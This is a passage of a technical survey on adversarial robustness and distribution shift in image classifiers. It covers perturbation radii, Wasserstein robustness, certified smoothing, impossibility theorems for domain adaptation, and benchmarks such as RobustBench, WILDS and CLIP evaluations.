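Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, take ten steps of size 2/255 to find each perturbation within a radius of 8/255. They estimate that a training iteration then takes nine times as much compute as an ordinary one.

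The search may miss the worst perturbation. To find out how likely this is, Mądry and colleagues restarted it from 100,000 random points around individual test images. The final losses for each image fell within a narrow range, with no outliers. Mądry and colleagues conjecture that other gradient-based attacks will not do much better, but the experiment cannot rule out a rare point with a much higher loss.

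### Two normal classes in 100 dimensions

Suppose two classes are equally common and each input has 100 coordinates. Within each class, the coordinates are independent and normally distributed with variance 1. The mean of every coordinate is 0.3 in the positive class and −0.3 in the negative class. The best classifier adds up the coordinates and predicts the positive class if the sum is above zero. For positive examples, the sum has a mean of 30 and a standard deviation of 10, so an error requires a sum at least 3 standard deviations below the mean.

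The worst perturbation of a positive example lowers every coordinate by ε and so lowers the sum by 100ε. The error rate is then the probability that a standard normal variable falls below −(3 − 10ε).

| Largest change per coordinate | Euclidean length of the change | Error rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.1% |
| 0.1 | 1 | 2.3% |
| 0.2 | 2 | 16% |
| 0.3 | 3 | 50% |

No other classifier can do better, because the adversary can lower every coordinate of the positive examples by ε and raise every coordinate of the negative ones by ε. The two classes are then normally distributed with means of ±(0.3 − ε), and the error rates in the table are the lowest possible for telling them apart. At a radius of 0.3, the two classes have the same distribution.

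A radius that looks small for each coordinate can allow a large change overall. A change of 0.3 is less than a third of a standard deviation in any one coordinate, but the same change in each of 100 coordinates has a total length of 3. In the earlier calculations, shifting the mean of a normal distribution that far reduced the effective size of 10,000 source examples to about 1.

### Wasserstein balls

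A Wasserstein ball can describe this movement of inputs as an uncertainty set for distributionally robust optimization. Let c(x, x′) = ½‖x′ − x‖₂² measure how far an input moves from x to x′. The Wasserstein distance W(q, p) is the lowest average of c over all ways of moving the probability in p so that it matches q. The ball contains every target distribution q with W(q, p) ≤ ρ.

In *Certifying Some Distributional Robustness with Principled Adversarial Training*, Sinha, Namkoong and Duchi (2017) train against the worst target in this ball. They make the cost of changing a label infinite, so the adversary can move only the inputs.

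Ordinary adversarial training limits every input to the same maximum distance, whereas a Wasserstein ball limits only an average over inputs, such as the mean squared distance. The adversary can therefore move only the inputs near the boundary between the classes. In the 100-dimensional example, a change of 0.1 per coordinate moves every input by a distance of 1 and produces an error rate of 2.3%. If the mean squared distance is still 1 but the adversary can choose which inputs to move, it can raise the error rate to 28%.

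### Why the guarantee needs a large penalty

Finding the worst target in a Wasserstein ball is usually intractable for a neural network. Sinha and colleagues therefore remove the limit on movement and charge the adversary for it. For a penalty γ, the loss on one example becomes

φ_γ(x, y) = max over x′ of [ℓ(h(x′), y) − (γ/2)‖x′ − x‖₂²],

and training minimizes the average of φ_γ over the source. A duality theorem connects the penalty to the radius:

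max over q with W(q, p) ≤ ρ of E_q[ℓ] = min over γ ≥ 0 of {γρ + E_p[φ_γ]}.

Any value of the penalty γ thus gives an upper bound on the worst-case loss at any radius. The bound is exact when the radius equals the average transport cost of the adversary's moves under that penalty. A larger penalty leads to shorter moves, so the bound is exact at a smaller radius.

Computing the bound requires finding the maximum in φ_γ. Suppose the gradient of the loss changes by at most L for each unit the input moves. The loss then curves upwards by at most L in any direction, while the penalty term curves downwards by γ. If γ is greater than L, the loss minus the penalty is concave, so it has a single peak that gradient ascent can find. If γ is smaller, there may be several peaks, and gradient ascent may stop at a lower one and understate the worst case.

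The same condition also limits how far each input moves. At the peak, the slope of the loss equals γ times the distance moved, so the distance cannot exceed the steepest slope divided by γ. Take a logistic loss with a single input x and a score of ax, where a > 0. Its slope is at most a and its curvature at most a²/4, so any γ above a²/4 limits the move to less than 4/a and the change in score to less than 4. Doubling a, the model's sensitivity to its input, halves the distance the guarantee covers.

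The condition also rules out networks with rectified linear units, a common component, because the output of these units has a sharp corner where the gradient jumps. Sinha and colleagues prove that finding the worst perturbation for such networks is NP-hard, so no known algorithm can always do it efficiently. They used smooth units instead for their experiments on MNIST, a collection of small handwritten-digit images. At their main penalty, the objective was concave for 98% of the training images, and test accuracy on unperturbed images was at least 99%. When they halved the penalty, concavity failed for more than 10% of the images. They say their method becomes a heuristic like the others when the adversary has a large budget.

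Their guarantee for new data also includes a term for sampling error, which they warn can be too large for practical use with deep networks. The difficulty of the inner maximization is therefore a good reason to limit the radius when a developer needs a proof, but anyone can still run PGD at a larger radius.

### Distance between the classes

A classifier can be correct on every perturbed input only if the perturbation balls around images from different classes do not overlap. If two such images are less than 2ε apart, the adversary can move both to the same point, and any classifier will be wrong about at least one of them.

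Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020), in *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, took four image data sets and measured the distance from each training image to the nearest one of a different class. Half the smallest distance is the largest radius at which balls around images of different classes don't overlap. In the table, pixel values run from 0 to 1, and the figure for the house-number data set leaves out three faulty images.

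| Data set | Smallest distance between classes | Largest radius without overlap | Usual radius |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits (MNIST) | 0.737 | 0.37 | 0.1 |
| Small photographs (CIFAR-10) | 0.212 | 0.106 | 0.031 |
| House numbers (SVHN) | 0.094 | 0.047 | 0.031 |
| Subset of ImageNet | 0.180 | 0.090 | 0.005 |

They also prove that if the classes are at least 2r apart, some classifier is perfectly accurate and robust up to radius r. It assigns each input to the nearest class. This works because an input moved by at most r is still within r of its own class and at least r from every other.

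The usual radius for CIFAR-10 is 0.031, or about 8/255. The classes are far enough apart to allow a radius of about 27/255, so overlap does not explain why networks fail at 8/255. However, the theorem assumes that the classifier knows every possible image of each class, while the measurements cover only the images collected. Learning such a classifier from a sample is harder. *Sample Complexity of Adversarially Robust Linear Classification on Separated Data* (2020) gives an example in which any line between two classes is accurate but only one is robust at the largest possible radius. Finding that line requires examples near the edges of the classes, and the number needed grows with the dimension.

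### Whether the label survives

Adversarial training keeps an input's original label after moving the input, whereas under covariate shift the label would follow p(y | x) at the new point. The two labels agree only if the move does not change the correct label. In the 100-dimensional example, a typical positive input has a sum of 30. If the adversary lowers every coordinate by 0.2, the sum is 10 and the input is still positive with a probability of 99.8%. If it lowers them by 0.3, the sum is 0 and the probability is 50%, but training still treats the label as certainly positive.

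Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020), in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, looked for perturbations that change the correct label. They used MNIST because it was the only image data set on which networks had become robust at large radii. For each of 100 test digits, a program found a training image of a different digit that was similar after small rotations and shifts, then moved the test image towards it as far as the radius allowed. One of the researchers also altered 50 digits by hand. Forty people then labelled both altered and unaltered digits. The researchers counted an alteration as successful if at least 70% of the people agreed on a new label.

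| Radius | Program | By hand |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 21% | 26% |
| 0.4 | 37% | 88% |

The measurements by Yang and colleagues would allow a radius of 0.37 on this data set, but people gave a fifth of the program's images a different label at a radius of 0.3. Most altered digits do not match any image in the data set, so a gap between its classes does not guarantee that an altered digit keeps its label.

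The researchers then tested a network proven to be at least 87% accurate on the test set under any perturbation up to 0.4. On the program's 100 images at that radius, the network gave the original label 96% of the time but agreed with the human labels 63% of the time. On the images altered by hand, it agreed with people 12% of the time. The proof was correct, but it guaranteed that the network would keep its label even when a change led people to give a different one.

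Training against larger radii made this problem worse. On the successful alterations at radius 0.3, an ordinary network agreed with people 33% of the time, and a network trained by PGD at that radius agreed 0% of the time. These percentages come from a few dozen images at most, but the other robust networks also did worse than the ordinary one. Adding rotations and shifts to the training data helped, but networks trained against large perturbations still agreed with people less often than the ordinary network did.

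MNIST is unusually simple, but Tramèr and colleagues cite similar results for CIFAR-10, a set of colour photographs in ten classes. In one experiment, perturbations of 25/255 reliably misled human labellers. In another, perturbations of 32/255 could make an image of one class resemble another class.

### Robust accuracy on CIFAR-10

RobustBench, a public leaderboard, tests image classifiers with AutoAttack, a combination of four attacks. The score is an upper limit on true robust accuracy, because a different attack could succeed where these fail.

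In *VanillaBench* (2026), Bunzel catalogued and analysed 98 networks for CIFAR-10 at a perturbation radius of 8/255. The most robust, a large network with a modification called MeanSparse, correctly classified 75.28% of attacked images and 93.6% of unperturbed ones. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) instead ranks a network by Bartoldson and colleagues first, with a score of 73.71%, less than two percentage points lower. In 2017, Mądry and colleagues reported 46% accuracy against the strongest attacks they tried. Progress has since slowed, and Bunzel's catalogue contains no CIFAR-10 network published after 2024.

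Accuracy falls quickly at larger radii. *Time-Efficient Evaluation and Enhancement of Adversarial Robustness in Deep Neural Networks* (2025) gives AutoAttack results for a much smaller network trained with PGD. The network's accuracy was 47% at 8/255, 33% at 12/255, 22% at 16/255 and 11% at 32/255, where guessing among the ten classes would give about 10%.

Bartoldson and colleagues investigated how much of the remaining error at 8/255 comes from labels that no longer fit the attacked images. Their network misclassified 2,629 of the 10,000 attacked test images. Three members of the team and GPT-4 labelled these images, and the three people also said whether their confidence was high or low. The researchers called an image valid if at least two of the four gave the original label, or if one person gave it with high confidence. They judged 727 images invalid. For 39% of these, the network and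 most of the people gave the same wrong answer.

If people could recognize every image that the network got right, their average accuracy on the full set would be 90.46%. This figure does not measure human robustness, because the attacks targeted the network. The study is also small, and its labellers were not independent of the research. Even so, the invalid images show that a perfect score would be undesirable at this radius. A classifier that always agreed with people would score about 93% on these images.

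Invalid images account for only 727 of the network's 2,629 errors. Leaving them out raises its accuracy to 79.49% and the human estimate to 96.46%, so most of the gap between the network and people remains. Bartoldson and colleagues also fitted curves to results from networks that varied in size and in the amount and quality of their training data. The curves level off near 90%, and reaching human performance would take about 10³⁰ arithmetic operations, or some 3,000 years on 25,000 high-end processors. These estimates extrapolate far beyond the trained networks and assume the same training method, so a better method could need less computation.

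### The cost in ordinary accuracy

Adversarially trained networks are usually less accurate on unperturbed images. Bunzel compared them with ordinary networks of the same or a similar design. Their accuracy was lower by an average of 7.6 percentage points on CIFAR-10 and 17.5 on CIFAR-100, both with a perturbation limit of 8/255, and by 8.5 points on ImageNet with a limit of 4/255. These figures are approximate, because about half of the comparisons used a related design and the networks also differed in their training data and methods. When Bunzel kept only pairs with the same design, the gap on CIFAR-100 fell to 14 points, while the other two hardly changed.

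Adding one coordinate to the two-class example shows how such a loss can be unavoidable. The new coordinate is either 1 or −1, and its sign matches the class 90% of the time. The best ordinary classifier combines it with the other 100 coordinates and is 99.9% accurate, but its accuracy falls to 61% at a radius of 0.3. At that radius, the other 100 coordinates provide no reliable information. A classifier that uses only the new coordinate is 90% accurate with or without the perturbation, and no classifier has a higher robust accuracy. A developer who wants the best robust accuracy therefore has to give up almost 10 percentage points of ordinary accuracy.

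Yang and colleagues dispute that real image tasks are like this. The argument for an unavoidable trade-off relies on classes that overlap or lie very close together, but the classes they measured were well separated. They found that robust training methods had large gaps between training and test accuracy, and that adding dropout narrowed these gaps for two of the methods. They conclude that better training could achieve high accuracy on both clean and perturbed images. Under their theorem, this is possible in principle at 8/255, but the networks in Bunzel's comparison have not achieved it.

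### Certified radii

An attack can show that a classifier fails, but only a proof can show that no perturbation within a given radius will succeed. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, provide one for a classifier built in the following way:

1. Make many copies of the input and add independent normal noise with standard deviation σ to every coordinate of each copy.
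2. Classify every copy with an ordinary classifier.
3. Predict the most common class.

With two classes, if a share p of all possible noisy copies would receive the winning class, no perturbation shorter than

R = σ Φ⁻¹(p)

can change the prediction. Here Φ⁻¹(p) is the number of standard deviations above the mean below which a share p of a normal distribution lies. With σ = 0.5, a share of 90% certifies a radius of 0.64, 99% certifies 1.16 and 99.9% certifies 1.55. Each further gain in radius requires the classifier to be wrong on far fewer noisy copies.

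The number of copies also limits the radius, because p has to be estimated from them. If all 1,000 copies receive the same class, we can be 99.9% confident only that p is above 99.3%, which certifies a radius of about 2.5σ. Using 100,000 copies raises the radius to about 3.8σ. More noise would allow a larger radius, but it also obscures the image, so the ordinary classifier makes more mistakes.

In the 100-dimensional example, this certificate is exact for the best classifier if we know p. Certified accuracy is then 97.7% at a Euclidean radius of 1, 84% at 2 and 50% at 3. It falls because larger perturbations actually cause more errors. For complex networks, a certificate may also fail to cover inputs whose classification no perturbation within the radius would change.

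On ImageNet, Cohen and colleagues certified 49% accuracy at a Euclidean radius of 0.5. A perturbation of that size could change one coordinate by 127 brightness levels, or every coordinate of a 224 by 224 colour image by only a third of a level.

### Other radii and other kinds of change

Robustness at one radius may disappear just beyond it. Tramèr and colleagues note that a network trained on MNIST at a radius of 0.3 has very little robustness at 0.4. Insensitivity to meaningful changes carries over to larger radii more easily. Networks trained at 0.2 were more vulnerable than an ordinary network to perturbations of 0.3 or more that changed the correct label.

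Results for other measures of size are mixed. Sinha and colleagues trained with Euclidean distance and also tested perturbations limited by the largest change per coordinate. With small budgets, their network matched networks trained specifically for that limit. With large budgets, it did worse than those networks against large attacks. Neither kind of limit covers every perturbation the other allows. On CIFAR-10, which has 3,072 coordinates, a perturbation that changes every coordinate by 8/255 has a Euclidean length of 1.74, well above the usual Euclidean limit of 0.5. But that Euclidean limit allows a change of 127 levels in one coordinate, which the 8/255 limit forbids. *Auto-ART* (2026), a framework for automated robustness testing, therefore attacks networks from the 8/255 leaderboard at several radii and under three measures of size.

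Many ordinary changes to an image lie outside all of these balls. Halving the brightness of a daytime photograph lowers a coordinate from level 200 to level 100, a change of more than twelve times the usual limit, but a person would still recognize what the photograph shows.

Training against small perturbations can still help with some larger changes. Sinha and colleagues trained a simulated controller to balance a pole on a moving cart while an adversary slightly altered the state after each action. They then tested the controller under different physics. Over 1,000 trials of at most 400 steps each, the average number of steps before failure was as follows.

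| Change | Ordinary training | Robust training |
|---|---|---|
| None | 400 | 400 |
| Pole twice as heavy | 150 | 334 |
| Pole half as long | 245 | 400 |
| Gravity five times as strong | 190 | 399 |

The task has only a few variables, and all three changes make the pole harder to balance in much the same way as the training perturbations did.

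## When the target lies far from the training data

If the target contains inputs that the source never produces, neither the covariate-shift assumption nor more source data can determine their labels. Any prediction for those inputs depends on a further assumption about how labels relate to inputs outside the range of the source.

### Inputs the source never produces

Suppose a share m of the target's probability lies on inputs where the source density is zero, and the model's error rate on the rest of the target is e. The data then allow any target error between

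(1 − m)e and (1 − m)e + m.

In the age-group example where the source has no old people, m is 50% and e is 2%, so the target error could be anywhere from 1% to 51%. The weighted estimate of 1% is the lower end of this range. If the source covers none of the target, the range is 0 to 100%.

Dong, Liu and Mao (2025) observe in *On the Hardness of Unsupervised Domain Adaptation* that unlimited labelled source data and unlimited unlabelled target data would determine both input distributions exactly, but would determine the correct labels only where the source has support.

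*Support and Invertibility in Domain-Invariant Representations* (2019) calls missing support typical of many high-dimensional problems in modern machine learning. Suppose the source is spread evenly over a cube with sides of length 1, and the target over the same cube shifted by 0.1 in every coordinate. The source cube contains 90% of the target when there is one input, but only 0.9^40, or about 1.5%, when there are 40.

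Assuming that the expected loss changes smoothly gives a bound. Suppose the model's expected loss at an input changes by at most L for each unit of distance. Let D be the Wasserstein distance between source and target, with the cost of each move equal to its length. Then

target risk ≤ source risk + L × D.

With a source risk of 5% and L = 0.1, the bound is 15% at an average distance of 1 and 35% at a distance of 3. At 9.5 it reaches 100% and is useless. We cannot determine L from the source data for the region they do not cover, because the labels there could change faster than anywhere in the sample. The assumption can also fail for a classifier with 0-1 loss, since its expected loss can jump where its prediction changes.

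### Which pairs of assumptions are insufficient

Ben-David, Luu and colleagues (2010), in *Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation*, studied a learner with labelled source examples and unlabelled target inputs. They considered three assumptions:

- Covariate shift holds.
- The two input distributions look similar to the model family. For any two models in the family, the region where they disagree has almost the same probability in the source and the target.
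- At least one model in the family has a low error on both distributions.

Earlier work had shown that the second and third assumptions together are enough for learning, even with unweighted training. Ben-David and colleagues proved that covariate shift cannot replace either of them. When covariate shift is paired with only one of them, there are source and target distributions on which every learner can fail, whatever the sample sizes. For each learner, some labelling consistent with that pair of assumptions gives a target error of at least 50% with a probability of at least one half.

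Covariate shift and similar inputs are not enough to guarantee a low error rate on the target. Suppose 2,000 points lie along a line and are assigned alternately to the source and the target. Every model in the family is a threshold, which predicts 1 below some point and 0 above it. Two thresholds disagree on an interval, and any interval contains the same share of source points as of target points, to within 0.1 percentage points. Suppose also that every source point is labelled 0. The target points could all be 0 or all be 1, and covariate shift holds in both cases because no point belongs to both distributions. The learner receives the same data in both cases, so its target error rates under the two labellings add up to 100%, and at least one of them is 50% or more.

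The theorem that assumes covariate shift and a good shared model uses a different arrangement. The source is uniform between 0 and 1, with labels of 1 below 0.85, 0 from 0.85 to 0.95, and 1 above 0.95. All target inputs lie above 0.95. There, the source and target again occupy alternate points, so the target labels could all be 1 or all be 0. A good shared model exists in both cases, but the learner cannot tell which one it needs. If the target labels are 1, a threshold at 1 makes no target errors and is wrong on 10% of the source. If they are 0, a threshold at 0.85 makes no target errors and is wrong on 5% of the source.

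The same arrangement without the alternating points shows how much can depend on the decision to use weights. Suppose the source covers the whole top interval and the target labels there are 1, as covariate shift requires. Unweighted training chooses the threshold with the lowest source error, 0.85, and gets every target input wrong. Weighted training counts only the examples above 0.95 and gets every target input right. If the target labels are 0 instead, covariate shift does not hold and the results are reversed. The source sample and the unlabelled target inputs are identical in both cases, so they cannot be used to tell whether weighting will help or harm.

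These proofs rely on sources and targets that never overlap, but Ben-David and colleagues say the phenomena would not change if the points missing from the source had a very small source probability. This does weaken the result somewhat, since a large enough source sample would eventually include those points. For any given sample size, though, the probability can be made small enough that the sample almost certainly misses them.

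### Hardness when the weights are small

Two years later, Ben-David and Urner (2012), in *On the Hardness of Domain Adaptation*, showed that learning can require enormous samples even when the source covers the target well. Redko, Morvant and colleagues (2020), in *A Survey on Domain Adaptation Theory*, give the exact statement. No importance weight exceeds 2, the family contains only the two models that give every input the same label, and one of those models is perfect on the target. A single labelled target example would therefore settle the matter. Without one, no algorithm can guarantee an error of at most ε with probability 1 − δ if the source and target samples together contain fewer than

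√((1 − 2(ε + δ)) × N)

examples, where N is the number of possible inputs. With a trillion possible inputs and ε = δ = 0.1, this is about 775,000.

One construction that fits these conditions randomly labels half of the inputs 1 and the other half 0. The source distribution is uniform over all the inputs, and the target distribution is uniform over one of the two halves. The learner can't tell which half unless at least one input appears in both the source and target samples, which is unlikely until the sample sizes reach about the square root of the number of inputs.

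The difficulty here is estimating the weights when nearby inputs provide no information about one another. The variance of the weights is not the obstacle, since the effective sample size is half the actual one and a learner who knew the exact weights would need only one source example with a nonzero weight.

Smoothness helps, but less as the number of input variables grows. Redko and colleagues also give a version in which the labelling function changes by at most λ per unit of distance over a d-dimensional cube, and N in the formula becomes (λ + 1)^d. With λ = 2 and the same ε and δ, the minimum is about 46,000 examples for 20 input variables and 2.7 billion for 40.

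Ben-David and Urner also have a positive result, which shows that cheap unlabelled target inputs can make up most of the sample. Their method has three steps:

1. Divide the input space into small boxes.
2. Discard every source example in a box that contains no target input.
3. Train on the remaining examples, without further weighting.

If the classes are separated by a margin and the source covers the target's boxes well enough, the method needs only about as many labelled examples as ordinary learning. The number of unlabelled target examples it needs grows with the number of boxes. For a margin of 0.1 on a cube with sides of length 1, there are 225 boxes in two dimensions and about 10¹⁵ in ten.

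Dong and colleagues argue that results of this kind give too much importance to hard but rare cases. They instead assume a probability distribution over problems, each consisting of a source, a target and a labelling function. The best learner finds every labelling consistent with the data, adds up the probabilities of those that give each label, and predicts the label with the highest total. Suppose that in 95% of problems like the one with alternating points, the target points have the same label as their neighbours. The best learner copies the neighbouring labels and has an expected error of 5%, although the worst case is still 100%. This fairly describes why people successfully extrapolate in practice. But the 95% has to come from experience with similar problems, and the analysis assumes that the learner already knows the distribution.

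### How a shift multiplies model error

Even where the source covers the target, a slightly wrong model family can produce a large target error. In *Mitigating Covariate Shift in Misspecified Regression with Applications to Reinforcement Learning*, Amortila, Cao and Krishnamurthy (2024) study regression when the only thing known about the target is that no importance weight exceeds C. The model family contains a function within ε of the truth at every input, so that function's mean squared error is at most ε² on any target. Yet ordinary least squares can choose a function with a target error of almost Cε², even with unlimited data.

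For example, let ε = 0.1 and C = 25, and suppose the target occupies a region that makes up 4% of the source. One function in the family is wrong by 0.1 everywhere. Another is wrong by slightly less than 0.5 in the target region and exactly right elsewhere. The source error is 0.01 for the first and slightly less than 0.04 × 0.25 = 0.01 for the second, so least squares selects the second. The second function's target error is close to 0.25, about 25 times that of the first.

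With target inputs and accurate weights, weighted training would choose the first function. Amortila and colleagues propose a method for when that information is missing, called disagreement-based regression. It compares each function f with every alternative g, but only on the inputs where their predictions differ by at least τ:

min over f of max over g of (1/n) Σᵢ 1{|f(xᵢ) − g(xᵢ)| ≥ τ} × [(f(xᵢ) − yᵢ)² − (g(xᵢ) − yᵢ)²].

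The indicator 1{·} is 1 when the condition holds and 0 otherwise. In the example, with τ = 0.3, the two functions differ by only 0.1 outside the target region, so the method ignores those inputs. The second function's small gains elsewhere no longer offset its large errors in the target region, and the method selects the first.

With τ = 3ε, the target error is at most 17ε² plus a sampling term proportional to C/n. The first term no longer depends on the size of the shift, but its constant is large. The term is 0.17 when ε = 0.1, and it improves on the least-squares bound only when C is above 17. Amortila and colleagues can reduce the constant to 10, but convergence is then slower.

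The method shows that the multiplication can be avoided in principle, but it does not appear to be computationally tractable. It also requires the family to contain a function that is close to the truth at every input. If the best function is close only on average over the source, its errors may be concentrated in the target region, and no method that must choose from the family can avoid the multiplication.

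### Large shifts that do little harm

A shift can also be very large but have little effect. Suppose the source records are all from one year and the target records are all from the next. The date separates the two samples perfectly, so the support condition fails and the chi-square divergence is infinite. But if the label does not depend on the date once the other inputs are known, a model that leaves out the date is unaffected. The earlier example, in which only four of the 40 shifted inputs mattered, was a milder case.

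A source can also have very few examples in part of the target and still have enough of them nearby. Kpotufe and Martinet (2018), in *Marginal Singularity, and the Benefits of Labels in Covariate-Shift*, measure this with a transfer exponent γ. Let B(x, r) be the ball of radius r around a target input x. The exponent is γ if, for some constant c > 0 and all small radii,

P(B(x, r)) ≥ c × r^γ × Q(B(x, r)),

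where P and Q are the source and target probabilities of the ball. If the weights have an upper limit, γ can be 0. A larger γ means that the source thins out faster near some target inputs.

If the target is uniform between 0 and 1 and the source has density 2x, the weight, 1/(2x), goes to infinity near zero, and its mean square is infinite too. Judged by effective sample size, this source looks useless. But the interval from 0 to r has a source probability of r² and a target probability of r, so γ is only 1. If the label depends smoothly on the input, nearest-neighbour classification can use source labels from slightly further away. According to Kpotufe and Martinet's rate, n source examples with d inputs are worth roughly n^((d + 2)/(d + 2 + γ)) target examples. Here d is 1, so 10,000 source examples are worth about 1,000 target examples, ignoring constants.

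Neither the mean squared weight nor the transfer exponent replaces the other. Ma, Pathak and Wainwright (2023) point out in *Optimally Tackling Covariate Shift in RKHS-Based Nonparametric Regression* that two normal distributions with the same mean and different widths can have a finite mean squared weight but an infinite transfer exponent.

Their own results concern kernel regression when the kernel model can represent the true relation. If no weight exceeds B, kernel ridge regression without weights achieves nearly the best possible error rate, as long as the penalty on complexity is well chosen. The practitioner needs to know only B, and should use a smaller penalty when B is larger. For one common class of kernels, whose eigenvalues fall as 1/j², the error scales as (B/n)^(2/3), ignoring logarithmic factors. With B = 8, the best penalty is half as large as without a shift, and the error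 is four times as large, the same as with an eighth of the data and no shift.

But it matters how complexity is limited. Without a shift, penalizing complexity and choosing the best-fitting function below a fixed level of complexity both give the best rate. Ma and colleagues prove that the second approach can be worse under covariate shift, even when the limit is exactly the complexity of the true function. Ge and colleagues had noted this exception to unweighted training.

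When the weights have no maximum but a finite mean square V², Ma and colleagues instead weight the examples and truncate the largest weights, which also gives nearly the best possible rate. For a model with D dimensions, the squared error falls as V²D/n, whereas the earlier theory of Cortes and colleagues gave only its square root. With V² = 2.78, D = 10 and n = 10,000, these are about 0.003 and 0.05, apart from constants. Truncation with a carefully chosen limit works well here, although Cortes and colleagues had doubted that it was a good general remedy.

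None of these results covers a target region that the source leaves empty. They show that a large divergence is a reason to examine where the two distributions differ, but does not by itself predict failure.

### Benchmarks with natural shifts

Natural shifts come from changes such as new photographers, hospitals or cameras, while synthetic shifts are made by a program that blurs or perturbs existing images. In *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020) tested whether robustness to synthetic shifts carries over to natural ones by evaluating 204 models trained for ImageNet under 213 test conditions.

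Models that do better on one test set tend to do better on others, so the researchers measured effective robustness, which is how far a model's accuracy on the shifted data exceeds the accuracy predicted from its standard test score. Suppose ordinary models that score 75% on the standard test usually score 63% on new photographs. A model that scores 75% on the standard test and 66% on the new photographs has an effective robustness of 3 points.

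"Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification" (Taori et al., 2020) found that robustness to synthetic shifts often transferred little or not at all to natural shifts. Most methods designed for robustness, including adversarial training, gave no consistent gain on the natural shifts. The main exception was training on larger and more varied data, which helped in several cases but still left most of the gap.

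Hendrycks, Basart and colleagues (2021) disagree in part. In *The Many Faces of Robustness*, they found that artificial changes to the training images could improve accuracy on some real shifts, especially in texture and local image statistics, but did not help with others, such as a change of geographical region. The two studies are compatible if a synthetic change helps mainly when it resembles the natural one.

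A natural shift can also undo adversarial robustness. When Li, Wang and colleagues (2024) attacked 706 adversarially trained models on data from shifted distributions in *OODRobustBench*, the models' robust accuracy fell severely. The models that were most robust on familiar data still tended to be the most robust on the shifted data.

The main evidence on methods that use known groups in the training data comes from WILDS, a collection of ten data sets with shifts from real applications (Koh, Sagawa and colleagues, 2021). They compared ordinary training with several alternatives, including group distributionally robust optimization and CORAL, which makes the network's features have similar means and correlations in different groups. The table gives results for three of the tasks. The first is scored by macro F1, which averages over species a score that combines missed and false detections,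 and the other two are scored by accuracy.

| Task | Target | Ordinary training, familiar data | Ordinary training, target | CORAL, target | Group robust training, target |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Animal species in photographs | New cameras | 47.0 | 31.0 | 32.8 | 23.9 |
| Tumours in tissue slides | New hospital | 93.2 | 70.3 | 59.5 | 68.4 |
| Toxic online comments | Worst demographic group | 92.2 | 56.0 | 65.6 | 70.0 |

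For the comments, the figure for familiar data is the average over all groups. The tumour results varied by 6 to 8 points between training runs, so the differences between methods there may be due to chance.

Group robust training gained 14 points on the comments, where the training data already included every demographic group and the method only had to give some groups more weight. It gained nothing on the cameras and hospitals, where the target was a new group, and reweighting photographs from the old cameras cannot supply photographs from a new one. Adding unlabelled data did not solve the problem either. Later in 2021, Sagawa, Koh and colleagues extended the benchmark to test methods that align features or train on the model's own predictions, and reported limited success.

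### Broad pretraining

Models trained on very large and varied datasets do much better on many of these shifts. OpenAI's CLIP, released in 2021, learned from 400 million captioned images and can classify an image by comparing it with a description of each class. Radford, Kim and colleagues compared CLIP with a standard network trained on ImageNet in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (2021). Both were 76.2% accurate on the ImageNet test set.

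| Test set | Trained on ImageNet | CLIP |
|---|---|---|
| New photographs collected in the same way | 64.3% | 70.1% |
| Household objects in unusual positions | 32.6% | 72.3% |
| Sketches | 25.2% | 60.2% |
| Art, cartoons and other renditions | 37.7% | 88.9% |

CLIP did not use ImageNet's training labels, so the comparison involves different training data as well as different methods. CLIP's 400 million training images came from the internet and include many sketches and cartoons, so a sketch may be an ordinary input for it.

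Fang, Ilharco and colleagues (2022) tried to separate the possible causes of robustness in *Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training*. They varied the size of the training set, its contents, the use of language and the loss function. The diversity of the training images explained most of the robustness, and the other factors contributed little or nothing.

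Varied training data could help because the model has seen images like those in the test, or because it has learned something more general. Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues (2023) tested the first explanation in *Does CLIP's Generalization Performance Mainly Stem from High Train-Test Similarity?* They removed the training images most similar to the test sets, until the rest were no more similar to the test sets than ImageNet is. A CLIP model trained on the remaining images lost accuracy on some of the test sets but still did well overall.

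Removing near matches still leaves other sketches and paintings in the training set. In *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization* (2024), Mayilvahanan, Zimmermann and colleagues therefore removed whole styles and trained CLIP only on natural photographs. Its accuracy on renditions fell substantially. The two experiments suggest that CLIP can do without close copies of the test images, but that much of its success with a style depends on having seen that style in training.

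Old test sets are not enough to determine how far current models extrapolate. Li, Klein and colleagues (2025) argue in *LAION-C* that blur and compression, which earlier benchmarks used as unfamiliar distortions, are now common in training data. They created six new distortions intended to be unfamiliar even to models trained on internet-scale collections. These were hard for many models, including GPT-4o and Gemini, but the best models matched or exceeded the best human participants. This is evidence that the best models can extrapolate to new distortions of familiar objects. It does not cover cases where the relation between input and label in the new region is unknown, and newer models may do better than those tested.

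In covariate shift terms, broad pretraining largely replaces a narrow source with one that covers more of the target. How much this helps in practice depends on whether the pretraining data contain anything like the intended use. Developers often do not publish those data, so results on a new test set from the target are usually better evidence than a good score on an old benchmark.

### Target labels, broader data and abstention

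Labelling a random sample of target inputs gives a direct estimate of the model's error on the target, however far the target is from the source. If the true error is 11%, an estimate from 200 labels has a standard error of about 2.2 percentage points. In the impossibility examples, where no amount of unlabelled data would help, one target label is enough to choose between the two labellings.

Target labels are also useful for training. In the example with source density 2x, 10,000 source examples were worth about 1,000 target examples, so another 1,000 labelled target examples would roughly double the useful data. The best inputs to label are those that the classifier from the earlier checklist assigns to the target with near certainty.

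If target examples make up 5% of the enlarged training set, the effective sample size is at least 5% of the total, by the same argument as for minimum subpopulation shares. The target examples alone would provide that much, but source examples that overlap with the target can increase it. Rebalancing can be enough when the training data already includes all the important groups but some are rare, as with the online comments.

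A model can also abstain, which means passing an input to a person or giving no answer. One rule is to abstain when the estimated importance weight is above a limit. In the age-group example where the source has no old people, the model would answer only for the young. It would abstain on half of the target and have an error rate of 2% on the rest. The robust bias-aware classifier similarly gives every label the same probability far from the source. The model abstains more often as the shift grows, and it is of little use if it abstains on almost every input.

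### Weighted conformal prediction

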